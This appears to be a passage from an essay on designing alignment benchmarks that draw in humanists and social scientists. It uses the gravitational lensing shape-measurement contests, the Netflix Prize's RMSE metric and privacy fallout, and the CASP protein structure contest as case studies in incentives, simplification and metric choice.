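None of these surveys covered what history or sociology departments reward, so applying them to social scientists and humanists takes some guesswork. Publication is the clearest case. In *Sharing Is Caring*, Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017) reviewed about 100 shared tasks in language technology and found that around nine in ten teams submitted a paper on their system. They remark that taking part effectively guarantees acceptance. This benefits computer scientists, because their field values conference papers. But a historian's promotion often depends on a book, and a political scientist's on articles in the discipline's own journals, so a short workshop paper may count for almost nothing in either field.

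Organisers could instead arrange for a journal in the entrants' own discipline to publish the results. Richard, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Practical issues*, a guide for contest organisers, advise approaching editors before the contest begins and offering entrants co-authorship of the main paper. *With Registered Reports Towards Large Scale Data Curation* (2020) proposes the same reward for researchers who label data. It predicts that the reward will work if the venue is respected and the paper likely to have a high impact, but that senior researchers will join only if they have a direct use for the results. These predictions are untested, and being one of 50 authors probably counts for less in fields where people usually write alone.

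People also disagree about who should get credit for labelling. When Parra Escartín and colleagues asked people in language technology who should be an author of a shared task's overview paper, most wanted to include the organisers, but they split about evenly on whether to include the lead annotators. Scholars who agree to label data for an alignment benchmark should therefore settle authorship beforehand.

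Rare data may be the most useful way to attract scholars, because they can use it for research in their own field. If a benchmark collected thousands of disagreements about chatbot replies from people in 20 countries, along with their reasons, a political scientist could write about them for a political science journal, whatever their team's score. This only works if the organisers record and release the reasons, rather than just an average rating.

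A meeting has some value for anyone who wants collaborators, but a humanist might gain more from a session at their own discipline's annual conference than from a workshop full of engineers. Professional standing is harder for an organiser to provide. Richard and colleagues describe CASP, a long-running contest in predicting protein structure, as so central to its field that specialists more or less have to take part to gain recognition. Sociologists don't need to enter a new alignment contest to gain recognition in their field, and their colleagues may never have heard of it.

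The work and money needed to enter also affect who takes part. People who had withdrawn from shared tasks told Parra Escartín and colleagues about demanding entry requirements, poor documentation and more work than they had expected. Of all the respondents, 81% thought well-resourced groups had an unfair advantage. A humanities scholar with no programmer and no computing budget would be at an even greater disadvantage. Prize money does little to help, since it arrives after the work and most entrants get none. A small grant at the start, enough to pay for a programmer or some relief from teaching, would probably bring in more of these scholars.

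## Simplifying the problem so that outsiders can start: the gravitational lensing contests

Organisers can also make it easier for outsiders to enter by simplifying the problem. Between 2005 and 2014, cosmologists ran a series of contests on a single measurement problem, removing some of its difficulties in one round and restoring them in another. The series shows the possible benefits and drawbacks of simplification.

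### The measurement problem

Gravity bends light, so matter between us and a distant galaxy slightly distorts the galaxy's image. Most of that matter is invisible dark matter, which cosmologists map using the distortion. They call the effect weak gravitational lensing and the stretching of the image shear. *Handbook for the GREAT08 Challenge* (Bridle, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, 2009) gives a typical shear of 0.03, which turns a circle into an ellipse 1.06 times as long as it is wide.

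Galaxies are not circles, though. On the same scale, a typical galaxy's own elongation is about 0.15 in each of the two directions that cosmologists measure, or five times the shear. Nobody can tell from one image how much of the elongation is due to lensing. But galaxies should point in random directions, so their own shapes cancel out in an average over many of them. With 10,000 galaxies the remaining uncertainty is

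0.15 / √10,000 = 0.0015

Future surveys needed an accuracy of about 0.0003, which by the same formula takes 250,000 galaxies.

Averaging can't remove an error that every measurement shares. The atmosphere and the telescope blur the image, and this blur can be up to ten times more elongated than the effect of the shear. The camera then divides the image into pixels and adds noise. A method that corrects badly for all this gives a biased answer:

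measured shear = (1 + *m*) × true shear + *c*

If *m* is 0.02, the method overstates every shear by 2%. If *c* is 0.001, it measures a shear of 0.001 where there is none. Astronomers can't check their methods on real galaxies, because they never see one without its shear. They have to test them on simulated galaxies to which they have applied a known shear.

### Opening the problem to outsiders

By 2005, cosmologists had at least nine conflicting measurements of how clumpy the universe's matter is, and they suspected that their methods of measuring galaxy shapes were at fault. *Image Analysis for Cosmology* (Kitching, Rhodes and colleagues, 2012) reviews the contests that followed.

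| Contest | Open to | Teams | Entries | Simulated galaxies | Shear across an image | Blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STEP1 | Lensing specialists | 14 | – | 0.7 million | Constant | Entrants had to work it out |
| STEP2 | Lensing specialists | 16 | – | 2 million | Constant | Entrants had to work it out |
| GREAT08 | Anyone | 9 | 50 | 30 million | Constant | Given as an equation |
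| GREAT10 | Anyone | 9 | About 100 | 50 million | Varying | Given as an equation |
| Mapping Dark Matter | Anyone, through Kaggle | 73 | 760 | 0.1 million | Constant | Given as a picture |

The first two rounds, STEP1 and STEP2 of the Shear Testing Programme, tested almost the whole process of analysing a telescope image. Entrants had to find the galaxies, discard overlapping ones and estimate the blur. In STEP1 they also had to tell galaxies from stars. STEP2 added more realistic galaxies, with features such as spiral arms. The organisers scored entries by *m* and *c* and found that existing methods were good enough for the surveys of the time. But the process had so many steps that they couldn't tell which one caused the remaining errors.

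GREAT08, short for Gravitational Lensing Accuracy Testing 2008, isolated one step, which was estimating the shear. Each galaxy appeared roughly in the centre of its own small image, all 10,000 galaxies in a set had the same shear, and entrants received the equation for the blur. The organisers had decided that this was a statistical problem, so they published their handbook in a statistics journal and appealed to experts in statistical inference and machine learning. PASCAL, a European machine-learning network, sponsored the contest.

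They also replaced *m* and *c* with a single score on a live leaderboard:

*Q* = 0.0001 / (mean squared error in the shear)

The target was a *Q* of 1,000, which corresponds to an error of about 0.0003. Answering zero every time scores about 0.1, and the methods astronomers had already used on real data scored around 10.

Only nine teams took part in the open contest, fewer than in either round for specialists. *Results of the GREAT08 Challenge* (Bridle, Balan and colleagues, 2009) lists five new groups besides the organisers' own entries. Two of these groups were computer scientists, five people in all, from the same Max Planck institute in Tübingen. But two of them, Reshad Hosseini and Matthias Bethge, won the main contest with a *Q* of 211. Antony Lewis, a Cambridge cosmologist from outside the lensing groups, came second with 131, and the organisers' best entry scored 119.

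### Why the winning method did not carry over

The usual approach was to measure each galaxy and then average the measurements. Lewis averaged the images first, by laying all 10,000 galaxies in a set on top of one another. Their irregularities cancelled out and left a smooth ellipse, whose shape showed the shear. This "stacking" requires locating each galaxy's centre accurately, which is hard in a faint, noisy image. Hosseini and Bethge avoided this problem by averaging the images' power spectra. A power spectrum describes how much detail an image contains at each scale and in each direction, and it stays the same wherever the galaxy sits in the frame.

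Both methods depended on every galaxy in the set having the same shear. In the real sky the shear varies from place to place, and cosmologists want to measure this variation. Stacking a whole survey would average it away. In the handbook, Bridle and colleagues had warned that methods relying too heavily on the simplifications might fail in later rounds. But they had also told entrants that they were free to use the simplifications, and with a prize for the highest *Q*, it made sense to do so.

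The organisers thought that stacking might still work over small patches of sky. GREAT10, which let both shear and blur vary across the image, included sets of images designed partly to test this. Another paper titled *Image Analysis for Cosmology* (Kitching, Balan and colleagues, 2012) reports that nobody submitted a stacking method.

The computer scientists Hosseini and Bethge made a real improvement to an idea that lensing researchers already had. They built on Lewis's method, which was based on a 1999 paper by Konrad Kuijken, an astronomer who was one of GREAT08's organisers.

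Lewis's other contribution lasted longer. He pointed out that fitting a simplified galaxy shape to a more complicated galaxy can itself bias the shear. Several lensing researchers took up the question, and it became a main subject of GREAT3, the third contest in the series. *GREAT3 results I* (Mandelbaum, Rowe and colleagues, 2014) found that realistic galaxy shapes changed *m* by about 1% for many methods, compared with a target of 0.2% for a planned space telescope. A contest can evidently teach researchers about a problem even when the winning method isn't useful. But a leaderboard gives no credit for such insights, so the GREAT08 organisers had to create a separate prize to recognise Lewis.

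### Making it easy to experiment

GREAT10 was closer to real astronomy than GREAT08, and entrants had to handle a terabyte of images. It attracted nine teams again. While it was still running, in the summer of 2011, some of the same cosmologists launched Mapping Dark Matter on Kaggle. Their aim was to generate ideas rather than to test methods for immediate use, and they followed eight rules:

1. Use no jargon or specialist file formats, and require no knowledge of stars or galaxies.
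2. Keep the data small enough for a USB stick and a slow connection.
3. Offer a desirable prize, such as a visit to a university or a conference rather than a laptop.
4. Make the question, and the answer that entrants submit, as simple as possible.
5. Choose a metric that a non-specialist can understand.
6. Put few limits on how often people can submit.
7. Provide training data, so that entrants can test their methods first.
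8. Keep the true answers and the simulation software secret.

In two months, 73 teams made 760 submissions, and the best score improved fastest in the first two weeks. GREAT10 is a good comparison because the two contests overlapped in time and used similar simulated galaxies. But Kaggle also brought its own community of contest enthusiasts, so the rules can't fully explain the eightfold difference in the number of teams. They probably explain some of it, because GREAT08 had already removed much of the astronomy and still attracted only nine teams. GREAT08 kept a specialist file format and a huge dataset, and it allowed each method only one resubmission a week.

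To keep the task simple, the organisers asked for the ellipticity of each galaxy instead of the shear. They scored entries by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between the submitted and true values. The best entries had an error of about 0.015, compared with 0.086 for SExtractor, the program astronomers use most often to detect objects and measure their shapes. SExtractor is a general-purpose tool, and the methods from STEP and GREAT08, which lensing specialists had designed for this problem, would have been a harder test.

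The simpler metric was also poor at detecting the errors that matter most in lensing. Suppose that a method has random errors of 0.015, which averaging would remove, and also adds a false ellipticity of 0.001 to every galaxy. Its score becomes

√(0.015² + 0.001²) ≈ 0.01503

The increase of 0.00003 is smaller than the gap between first and second place, yet a constant error of 0.001 is over three times what future surveys could tolerate. The organisers anticipated this and included 40,000 sheared galaxies in the test data so that they could calculate *m*, *c* and *Q* afterwards. Entries with low errors tended to have a high *Q*, but the leaderboard did not rank them by *Q*.

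### How large was the improvement?

Kitching and colleagues report that Mapping Dark Matter made shape measurement three times more accurate than in earlier published work and ten times more accurate than in earlier blind contests. Both figures seem to come from *Q* scores. The best entries scored about 5,000, while the two best published results were about 3,000 and 1,300, so the gain over the better one is about 1.7-fold. The tenfold figure matches a comparison with 488, the top score in a side contest that GREAT08 ran on low-noise images.

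These contests used images of very different quality. On a common definition, the signal-to-noise ratio was 40 in Mapping Dark Matter, 10 in GREAT08's main contest, 100 in its low-noise contest and about 10 to 20 in STEP. Bridle and colleagues had already cautioned that comparisons of *Q* across noise levels mean little. Mapping Dark Matter's galaxies were much clearer than most galaxies that surveys have to use, so its scores are not evidence that the methods would be as accurate on real data.

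Noise can't explain the whole tenfold gain, since the low-noise images in GREAT08 were clearer still. The size of the true shear may explain much of it. The shear was typically about 0.03 in GREAT08 and no more than 0.01 in each direction in Mapping Dark Matter. Consider a method that overstates shear by 2%, roughly the bias of Hosseini and Bethge's entry, and makes no other error:

Shear of 0.03: error = 0.0006, so *Q* ≈ 280

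Shear of 0.01: error = 0.0002, so *Q* = 2,500

The same method scores nine times higher on the second test. Some entries may well have been better than any earlier method, but the reported multiples don't reliably measure how much better.

The training data also made the task easier. Entrants in Mapping Dark Matter had 40,000 galaxies with the correct ellipticities, from the same simulation as the test galaxies. No astronomer could have such data for real galaxies. For GREAT08, the organisers had made the training galaxies slightly different from the test galaxies, to imitate an astronomer's imperfect knowledge. Many teams in Mapping Dark Matter trained neural networks or similar methods on the examples, and these might do worse on galaxies unlike the simulated ones.

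### Who came and who stayed

Most entrants in Mapping Dark Matter had no experience in astronomy. Martin O'Leary, who led early on, worked partly at the Scott Polar Research Institute. The third-place team, a computer scientist in Qatar and an analyst at Deloitte, borrowed techniques from signature verification and soundtrack restoration.

The winners, David Kirkby and Daniel Margala, came from a physics and astronomy department. They fitted a simple model to each image, as many astronomers would, and then used a neural network to correct the results. The fit alone came within about 1% of their winning score. Their software came from particle physics, so they brought something from outside. But they also won GREAT10, which suggests they didn't need the simplified version to take part.

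The five computer scientists from GREAT08 at first became more involved in the field. All of them co-wrote Kitching, Amara and colleagues (2011), *Gravitational Lensing Accuracy Testing 2010 (GREAT10) Challenge Handbook*, so they had moved from solving the task towards setting it. Two also helped to write up the GREAT10 results, and one of those, Michael Hirsch, had by then added an affiliation with a physics and astronomy department. But none of the five co-wrote the main GREAT3 results paper, and neither did any of the ten Mapping Dark Matter entrants who had helped to write up that contest. Some of them may have continued to work on lensing or related problems elsewhere, but there is little sign that the open contests gave the field a lasting group of computer scientists.

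The outsiders' methods had little visible influence. Of the 21 methods in GREAT3, three relied heavily on machine learning and one on stacking. Machine learning was spreading through many sciences anyway, so even those three may not have resulted from the contests.

Another test is which methods the surveys used. The Dark Energy Survey measured shear with two programs, im3shape and ngmix, in *The DES Science Verification Weak Lensing Shear Catalogues* (2015), and with im3shape and metacalibration in *DES Year 1 Results* (2017). Metacalibration adds a small, known shear to the real images and measures them again to see how the method responds. Both im3shape and metacalibration had been in GREAT3, but could not win because their teams included organisers. Metacalibration had entered only one of the contest's 20 branches. Its later use by a major survey shows that a method can be useful without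 ranking high in a contest.

The GREAT08 images were useful long after the contest ended. *IM3SHAPE* (2013) tested the im3shape software on them and reported a *Q* of 717, leaving out the small and noisy galaxies that would be excluded from a real analysis. The contest series helped lensing specialists improve their own tools, but it recruited few people to the field.

### Adding the difficulty back in stages

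The organisers planned from the start to restore the difficulties gradually. This was a useful check on methods, because the varying shear in GREAT10 would have exposed any that depended on constant shear. It did little to help newcomers, who had to wait more than a year for the next round and then faced a far larger task.

GREAT3, which ran from October 2013 to April 2014, offered several levels of difficulty at once. Teams could enter any of the 20 branches and earned points for each. The organisers recorded 1,525 submissions from 24 teams, including two they had set up themselves to test the system. The branches with ground-based images and constant shear show how each added difficulty affected participation.

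| Difficulty added to the basic task | Teams | Entries | Winning *Q* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22 | 250 | 1,211 |
| Real galaxy shapes | 20 | 195 | 1,121 |
| Several exposures to combine | 9 | 71 | 1,017 |
| Blur to be estimated from stars | 7 | 60 | 884 |
| All three | 2 | 11 | 800 |

This is the clearest evidence in the series of a trade-off between ease of entry and realism, because the organisers, the prize and the dates were the same throughout. It also suggests that some kinds of realism deter far fewer teams than others. Real galaxy shapes made the scientific problem harder but required no extra steps, and only two fewer teams entered. Combining exposures or estimating the blur meant building more software, and over half the teams stayed away, even though example scripts for these steps were available. Mandelbaum and colleagues likewise attribute the popularity of the first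 two branches to the small amount of software they required.

This suggests that an alignment benchmark should keep the difficult questions and remove the technical work. If the organisers ran the models and supplied the results in a readable form, a historian could study long conversations in which users disagree about the right reply. Keeping only the questions on which everyone agrees would also make the task easier, but it would resemble GREAT08's constant shear. A method that predicted the majority's answer could win, yet it would be little help where people disagree.

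Simplification is also riskier in alignment than it was in lensing. A simulated galaxy has a true shear whether or not it sits in the centre of its image, so the organisers could remove the surroundings without changing the correct answer. But if someone condenses what a teenager confided to a chatbot into two sentences, the omitted details may determine what the chatbot should do.

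## Choosing the score: the Netflix Prize and research on recommendation

Everyone in the lensing contests agreed that the goal was to measure shear accurately. Netflix had a vaguer goal, recommending films people would enjoy, and the score it chose for its 2006 contest measured something related but different. The contest brought many newcomers into research on recommender systems, which are programs that suggest films, products or articles. Researchers in the field still disagree about whether the score did more harm than good.

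### The contest

Netflix's program Cinematch predicted how many stars out of five a customer would give a film. By 2006 it had stopped improving, and the company's researchers had tried nearly everything they could think of, according to *Netflix Prize*, a section of the book *Bit by Bit*. That October, Netflix offered $1 million for predictions at least 10% more accurate than Cinematch's. The rules, in a copy posted by Jsoftware (2006), allowed almost anyone in the world to enter and also offered a $50,000 prize for each year's progress.

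Entrants received about 100 million ratings that 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films, and had to predict another 2.8 million that Netflix had withheld. An entrant who worked as a hedge-fund analyst explains in Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* that teams could submit once a day. The leaderboard showed their scores on one part of the withheld ratings, called the quiz set. Scores on the other part, the test set, decided the winner, and only Netflix could see them.

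The metric was root mean squared error (RMSE), which Mapping Dark Matter later used too. If *p* is a predicted rating, *r* the actual rating and *n* the number of ratings, then

RMSE = √( [(*p*₁ − *r*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *r*₂)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *r*ₙ)²] / *n* )

Lower is better. Predicting each film's average rating for everybody gives an RMSE of about 1.05. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the test set, and the winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, scored 0.8567 in 2009, according to Feuerverger (2012). The improvement was

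(0.9525 − 0.8567) / 0.9525 = 10.06%

A rival called The Ensemble, which combined dozens of teams, finished with the same score. It lost because it submitted its entry 24 minutes later, according to Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009), or 20 minutes later, according to Feuerverger. Fortune also reports that the winners beat 40,000 other teams from 186 countries. That figure probably includes every team that registered. If so, only about one in eight submitted valid predictions, based on the count of 5,169 given earlier.

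### What the formula rewards

Suppose that a customer has rated three films, and two programs try to predict the ratings.

| Film | Customer's rating | Program A | Program B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Third | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

Program A: √[(0.5² + 0² + 1.5²) / 3] ≈ 0.91

Program B: √[(1² + 0.5² + 0²) / 3] ≈ 0.65

B wins easily, even though A ranks all three films correctly and B would recommend the second film ahead of the customer's favourite. B's whole advantage comes from the third film, which the customer hated and neither program would have recommended.

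Konstan and Terveen, in *Human-centered recommender systems* (2021), identify this equal weighting of all films as one of three faults in the score. Another is that the test used films customers had already watched, whereas a useful recommendation is usually for something new. The third is that the task ignored context, such as whether someone was choosing a film at three in the morning after finishing a trilogy.

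RMSE did have practical advantages. Netflix could calculate it from old ratings without showing anyone a recommendation, and thousands of teams could compete on equal terms. An old copy of Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize* records a claim that even a 1% reduction in RMSE noticeably changes the ten films most recommended to a customer, though such a change doesn't necessarily improve the list.

Some evidence already suggested that accuracy could be a poor guide to the quality of a list. In 2004 Herlocker, Konstan, Terveen and a colleague compared many accuracy metrics on one dataset. The metrics fell into three groups, and those in different groups were uncorrelated, so a program could do well on one kind of accuracy and badly on another. Konstan and Terveen also describe a 2005 experiment in which users gave higher ratings to more varied lists, even when they liked the individual items less. A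 program that predicted those item ratings perfectly and listed the highest-rated items would have produced the less popular list.

Reed Hastings, who ran Netflix, told Fortune that the company had got much more than its money's worth. Konstan and Terveen note that Netflix never replaced its own algorithms with the winner, and suggest that the metric may be why. Netflix engineers later gave another reason, saying that the final entry's extra accuracy didn't justify the work of putting it into service. They said they had, however, adopted two methods from earlier in the contest.

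### What the newcomers contributed

Many of the leading teams came from machine learning and statistics. They included a University of Toronto group led by Geoffrey Hinton, four scientists from Budapest, and the AT&T Labs researchers who formed the core of the winning team. The teams are best known for developing matrix factorisation, which *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes as superior to the older method of finding customers with similar tastes.

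Matrix factorisation starts from a baseline prediction. In an example from Slee (2009), in *Netflix Prize*, a blog post about the results, a film's average rating is 3.45 and a customer's average is 2.55, so a simple baseline is halfway between, at 3. The program also gives each film a list of numbers, which might represent qualities such as quirkiness, and each customer a matching list for how much they like those qualities. If the film's numbers are 0.8 and −0.5 and the customer's are 1 and 0.4, the prediction is

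3 + (0.8 × 1) + (−0.5 × 0.4) = 3.6

The program works out these numbers from the ratings alone, so some have no obvious meaning.

Gavin Potter, who entered as "Just a guy in a garage", used the psychological idea of anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to a number they have recently seen or used. Someone who has just rated several films highly may rate the next one highly too. Potter didn't win, but Slee found similar ideas in the winning entry. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) puts better baselines first among the final year's improvements. The new baselines let a customer's typical rating drift over time, partly because people rate films in the context of others they have just rated. They also used the number of films the customer had rated that day. Slee doesn't establish whether any of these ideas came from Potter.

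Slee also notes that a model containing only these baseline effects was much more accurate than Cinematch had been at the start, but was useless for recommending films. Knowing that a customer is in a generous mood might add half a star to all of their predicted ratings, but it leaves the films in the same order. The effects were still worth modelling. Koren reports that better baselines also improved the parts of the system that dealt with individual taste. But an entrant could improve their score meaningfully by learning how people fill in rating forms, without learning anything about which films they would like.

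The newcomers did prove some experts wrong. In 2008, GroupLens, a University of Minnesota laboratory that had worked on recommendation since the 1990s, posted a comment on the contest. Its author had thought that predictions before the contest were already about as accurate as people's inconsistent ratings allowed. The winners improved accuracy by a further 10%, so there was room for improvement, although some of the gain came from predicting the inconsistencies.

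The contest had less to offer people who study culture. In November 2008 a self-described humanist who had read a newspaper article about it wrote to a mailing list for internet researchers. The message, *Research on collaborative filtering?*, asked for social or cultural studies of such systems, because the writer had found only papers about algorithms. Such a scholar might have been interested in one of the contest's hardest problems, predicting ratings for the cult comedy *Napoleon Dynamite*. The film had 116,362 ratings, but Slee calculated that the winning entry had an RMSE of 1.19 on it, the worst for any film with more than 50,000 ratings. An explanation of why audiences disagreed so much about the film would have won nothing unless somebody could use it to improve the predictions.

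### Did the prize narrow the field?

Konstan and Terveen, both of GroupLens, call the prize a disaster for human-centred research, though one "out of which great things bloomed". Their main evidence comes from RecSys, the field's leading conference. In 2007 it had 120 attendees, and four of its 16 papers were about interaction and user issues. By 2009 it had over 300, but only two of its 24 papers focused mainly on users.

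The share fell from 25% to 8%, but the number of papers is small. Distributing the six user-focused papers at random among the 40 would put at least four among the 16 from 2007 about 16% of the time. The 2007 conference is also a poor baseline because it was the first in the series and the contest had already been running for a year by then.

The argument over accuracy started before the prize. In *Being accurate is not enough*, presented at a conference in April 2006, McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006) warned that the focus on accuracy had been misguided and had even harmed the field. Konstan and Terveen list this paper among the responses to the prize, but it appeared six months before the contest began. Their history describes other parts of the change as already under way. Since the 1990s researchers had built fewer working systems and relied more on stored datasets, often with a single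 measure of error. Methods related to matrix factorisation were in use by 2000.

Researchers who cared about users responded to the prize by organising workshops and developing better ways to measure people's experience of recommendations. The organisers of a 2012 workshop on alternatives to RMSE included someone from Netflix. In the workshop's preface, Amatriain, Castells and colleagues wrote that rating error was still by far the most common offline measure, although users receive lists, not rating values. In the same year, Konstan and John Riedl's review *Recommender systems* described a field moving from pure work on algorithms towards questions of user experience, which suggests that the field did not simply decline.

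Larger counts of publications don't settle the question. Calero Valdez, Ziefle and Verbert (2016), in *HCI for Recommender Systems*, analysed the keywords of 9,432 publications and judged that topics from human-computer interaction (HCI) were underrepresented. But they chose the list of keywords themselves, and they also thought that interest in human factors had grown recently. Smyth (2026), in *People Who Liked This Also Liked*, studied more than 40,000 publications and found two communities, the larger of which had little or no connection with RecSys and similar venues. A count of RecSys papers could therefore miss user research that moved to other venues or was always published in them.

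Two descriptions of the same workshop series seem to disagree about how varied research on recommendation is. BEYOND 2025's *Beyond Algorithms* (2025) said that the field had "gradually narrowed its methodological diversity". A year later, BEYOND 2026's *Beyond Algorithms* (2026) said that scholars of psychology, marketing, media studies and sociology all study recommendation. Both could be right if those scholars mostly publish outside the main conferences. At the 2025 workshop, Tuzhilin (2025) argued that recommendation researchers had still made too little use of such disciplines.

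Researchers still relied on a few scores after moving from RMSE to newer metrics. Bauer, Zangerle and Said (2024) reviewed research on evaluating recommender systems and found that it rarely assessed qualities other than accuracy. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) report from that review that 32% of the papers used a single metric and over 70% used three or fewer. They have also received several peer reviews that objected to human-focused work because it didn't improve an algorithm. These peer reviews are the most direct evidence that the emphasis on scores puts some disciplines at a disadvantage, but the researchers reporting them favour human-centred work and don't say how common such reviews are.

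The prize probably sped up a change that had already begun. It enlarged the field, and Konstan and Terveen say the growth lasted. Several of the HCI researchers were still publishing on recommendation 15 years later, but as a group they seem to have become less prominent at the field's main conference. A later section discusses whether benchmarks have narrowed AI research as a whole.

### The cancelled sequel

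When Netflix awarded the prize in September 2009, it announced a second $1 million contest and said that it had removed all personal information from the first dataset. But two computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, had already identified some customers by matching their ratings and dates with reviews on a public film website. The matches exposed films that these customers had never reviewed in public, and a person's choice of films can hint at their politics or sexuality.

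Four customers sued Netflix over privacy in December 2009, and the US Federal Trade Commission also raised concerns. Netflix cancelled its planned second competition in March 2010. An alignment benchmark that released people's reasons for preferring one chatbot reply to another could be even more revealing than film ratings, because people often explain their choices with stories about their own lives. Organisers should get consent for that specific use and have someone try to identify the participants before releasing anything. They could also keep the most sensitive answers on a controlled server.

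### A procedure for choosing a metric

Organisers can look for gaps in a score before the contest opens.

1. **Name the concept without mentioning a formula.** For Netflix, it might have been "helping customers find films they will enjoy and might otherwise have missed".
2. **Try to beat the metric with something useless.** A model of rating habits alone, with no information about individual taste, would have revealed that RMSE could improve without better recommendations.
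3. **List the disciplines whose work cannot raise the score.** For each discipline that studies the concept, take an example of its best work and ask whether an entrant could use it to gain a place on the leaderboard.
4. **Add a second measure or a judged track for them.** It should have its own prize and appear alongside the main results.

For the Netflix Prize, the third step might have produced a table like this one.

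| Discipline | Possible contribution | Could it lower RMSE? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning | A better model of individual taste | Yes |
| Psychology of judgement | An account of how earlier ratings affect later ones | Yes |
| HCI | Explanations that help people decide whether to trust a recommendation | No |
| Marketing | A test of whether recommendations lead people to films they would have missed | No |
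| Sociology and media studies | A study of how recommendations change what a community watches | No |

The Netflix Prize appears to include psychology, but only the part that predicts ratings. A psychologist who studied whether people regretted their choices would have had no way to score. Listing particular contributions is therefore safer than asking whether a discipline is "relevant".

Adding a second measure works when organisers can calculate what they want to reward. Said and colleagues mention a 2021 contest linked to RecSys in which entrants predicted how people would respond to tweets while treating different users fairly, and a 2024 news contest that went beyond accuracy. Organisers should publish such scores separately. If the scores were combined into a weighted total, a team could make up for unfair recommendations with slightly better predictions, and entrants would tend to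 work on whichever part was easiest to improve.

Explanations and studies of social effects usually need judges. Judging costs more than running a formula and requires agreed criteria, which may be hard to find for interpretive work. But judges can reward someone who improves the test itself. The sociologists in the earlier example who noticed a flaw in the chatbot rating scale could not have raised any team's score by pointing it out. In a judged track, they could win a prize for it, and the organisers could correct the scale before the next round.

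## Keeping newcomers over repeated rounds: protein structure prediction

The Netflix Prize ended once a team had won it, so its newcomers had no second round to return to. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has run every two years since 1994. It combines numerical scores with human judges. Its best-known entrant, the AI company DeepMind, first took part in 2018 and had largely solved the contest's original problem by 2020.

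### How a round works

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and most proteins must fold into a particular shape to work. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so researchers have long tried to compute it from the amino acid sequence alone. Before CASP, they usually tested their programs on already published structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, one of the contest's assessment papers, notes that this could bias predictions towards the known answers, even when researchers were careful.

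CASP's organisers instead ask laboratories for structures that they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, describe the procedure:

1. The organisers release the protein's sequence and keep its structure secret.
2. Teams usually have three weeks to submit predicted structures. Automatic servers have 72 hours.
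3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory's structure.
4. The organisers publish all the predictions, hold a conference, and produce a special journal issue with papers by the assessors and selected entrants.

The assessors don't know who made each prediction, according to *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking*. Under the rules of CASP (2026), they can't enter the part of the contest they assess. They may add new measures, but where possible they also apply those from the previous round, so people can compare results over time.

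The experimental biologists supply the correct answers, as the online workers who labelled ImageNet did, but they get more in return. In its call for targets, CASP invites them to co-author papers in the special issue, and some recent predictions have been accurate enough to help them correct small errors in their own structures.

### Scoring a predicted shape

The main score is GDT_TS, the global distance test total score. It compares the predicted position of each amino acid with its position in the laboratory's structure. The distances are in ångströms (Å), which are ten-billionths of a metre. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula

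GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 Å of the right place, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. Suppose that a chain has 100 amino acids, and that a prediction puts 50 of them within 1 Å, 70 within 2 Å, 90 within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å. Its score is

(50 + 70 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 77.5

A score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right. At about 90, a prediction is roughly as accurate as an experiment, since experiments have errors too.

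Root mean squared error, the metric used in the Netflix Prize, would often be misleading here because a few large errors can dominate it. Two invented predictions for the same chain show the difference.

| Prediction | Errors | Root mean squared error | GDT_TS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 amino acids out by 0.5 Å, and 10 at a loose end out by 20 Å | 6.3 Å | 90 |
| B | All 100 out by 6 Å | 6.0 Å | 25 |

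B has the lower error, even though A is almost perfect apart from the loose end. GDT_TS also gives partial credit, so a newcomer who gets half of a protein right can see their progress.

### Which disciplines came, and when

The overview papers count research groups and countries rather than disciplines, so entrants' methods and affiliations are the best guide to which fields they came from. According to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, even in the first rounds entrants did quite well when a laboratory had already solved the structure of a related protein. Without such a template they did very badly, until they learned to assemble new structures from fragments of known ones. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) report in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that automatic servers were catching up with human teams by 2006.

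Others used physics, simulating the forces between atoms. In 2008 the organisers added a category called refinement, in which entrants improved a rough model. The organisers expected that only methods based on physics, or something like it, could get every atom in the right place.

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2019) report in *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* that deep learning first appeared at CASP in 2012. Most of them worked in a department of electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Missouri, and their system, MULTICOM, came third out of 98 in 2018. So computer scientists were already doing well at CASP when Google's DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold that year.

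| Round | Participation | Best predictions for single proteins (GDT_TS) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 98 predictors | Above 60, even for the hardest proteins |
| 2020 | 97 groups, 215 methods | About 95 for the easiest, 85 for the hardest |
| 2022 | About 70 groups per target (protein complexes only) | Slightly better than in 2020 |
| 2024 | 110 groups, 200 methods | Almost unchanged, with fewer poor results |

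AlphaFold led the field in 2018, when for the first time the best predictions got the fold right for most proteins. For 2020 DeepMind built an entirely different system, AlphaFold2. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that its predictions rivalled experiments for about two-thirds of the targets, and that another group did better on only four. DeepMind's own account, *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), gives a median score of 92.4. In the assessors' ranking AlphaFold2 got 244.0 points and the next group got 90.8. Those points measure how far a group stood above the average entrant, so they don't mean AlphaFold2 was 2.7 times as accurate.

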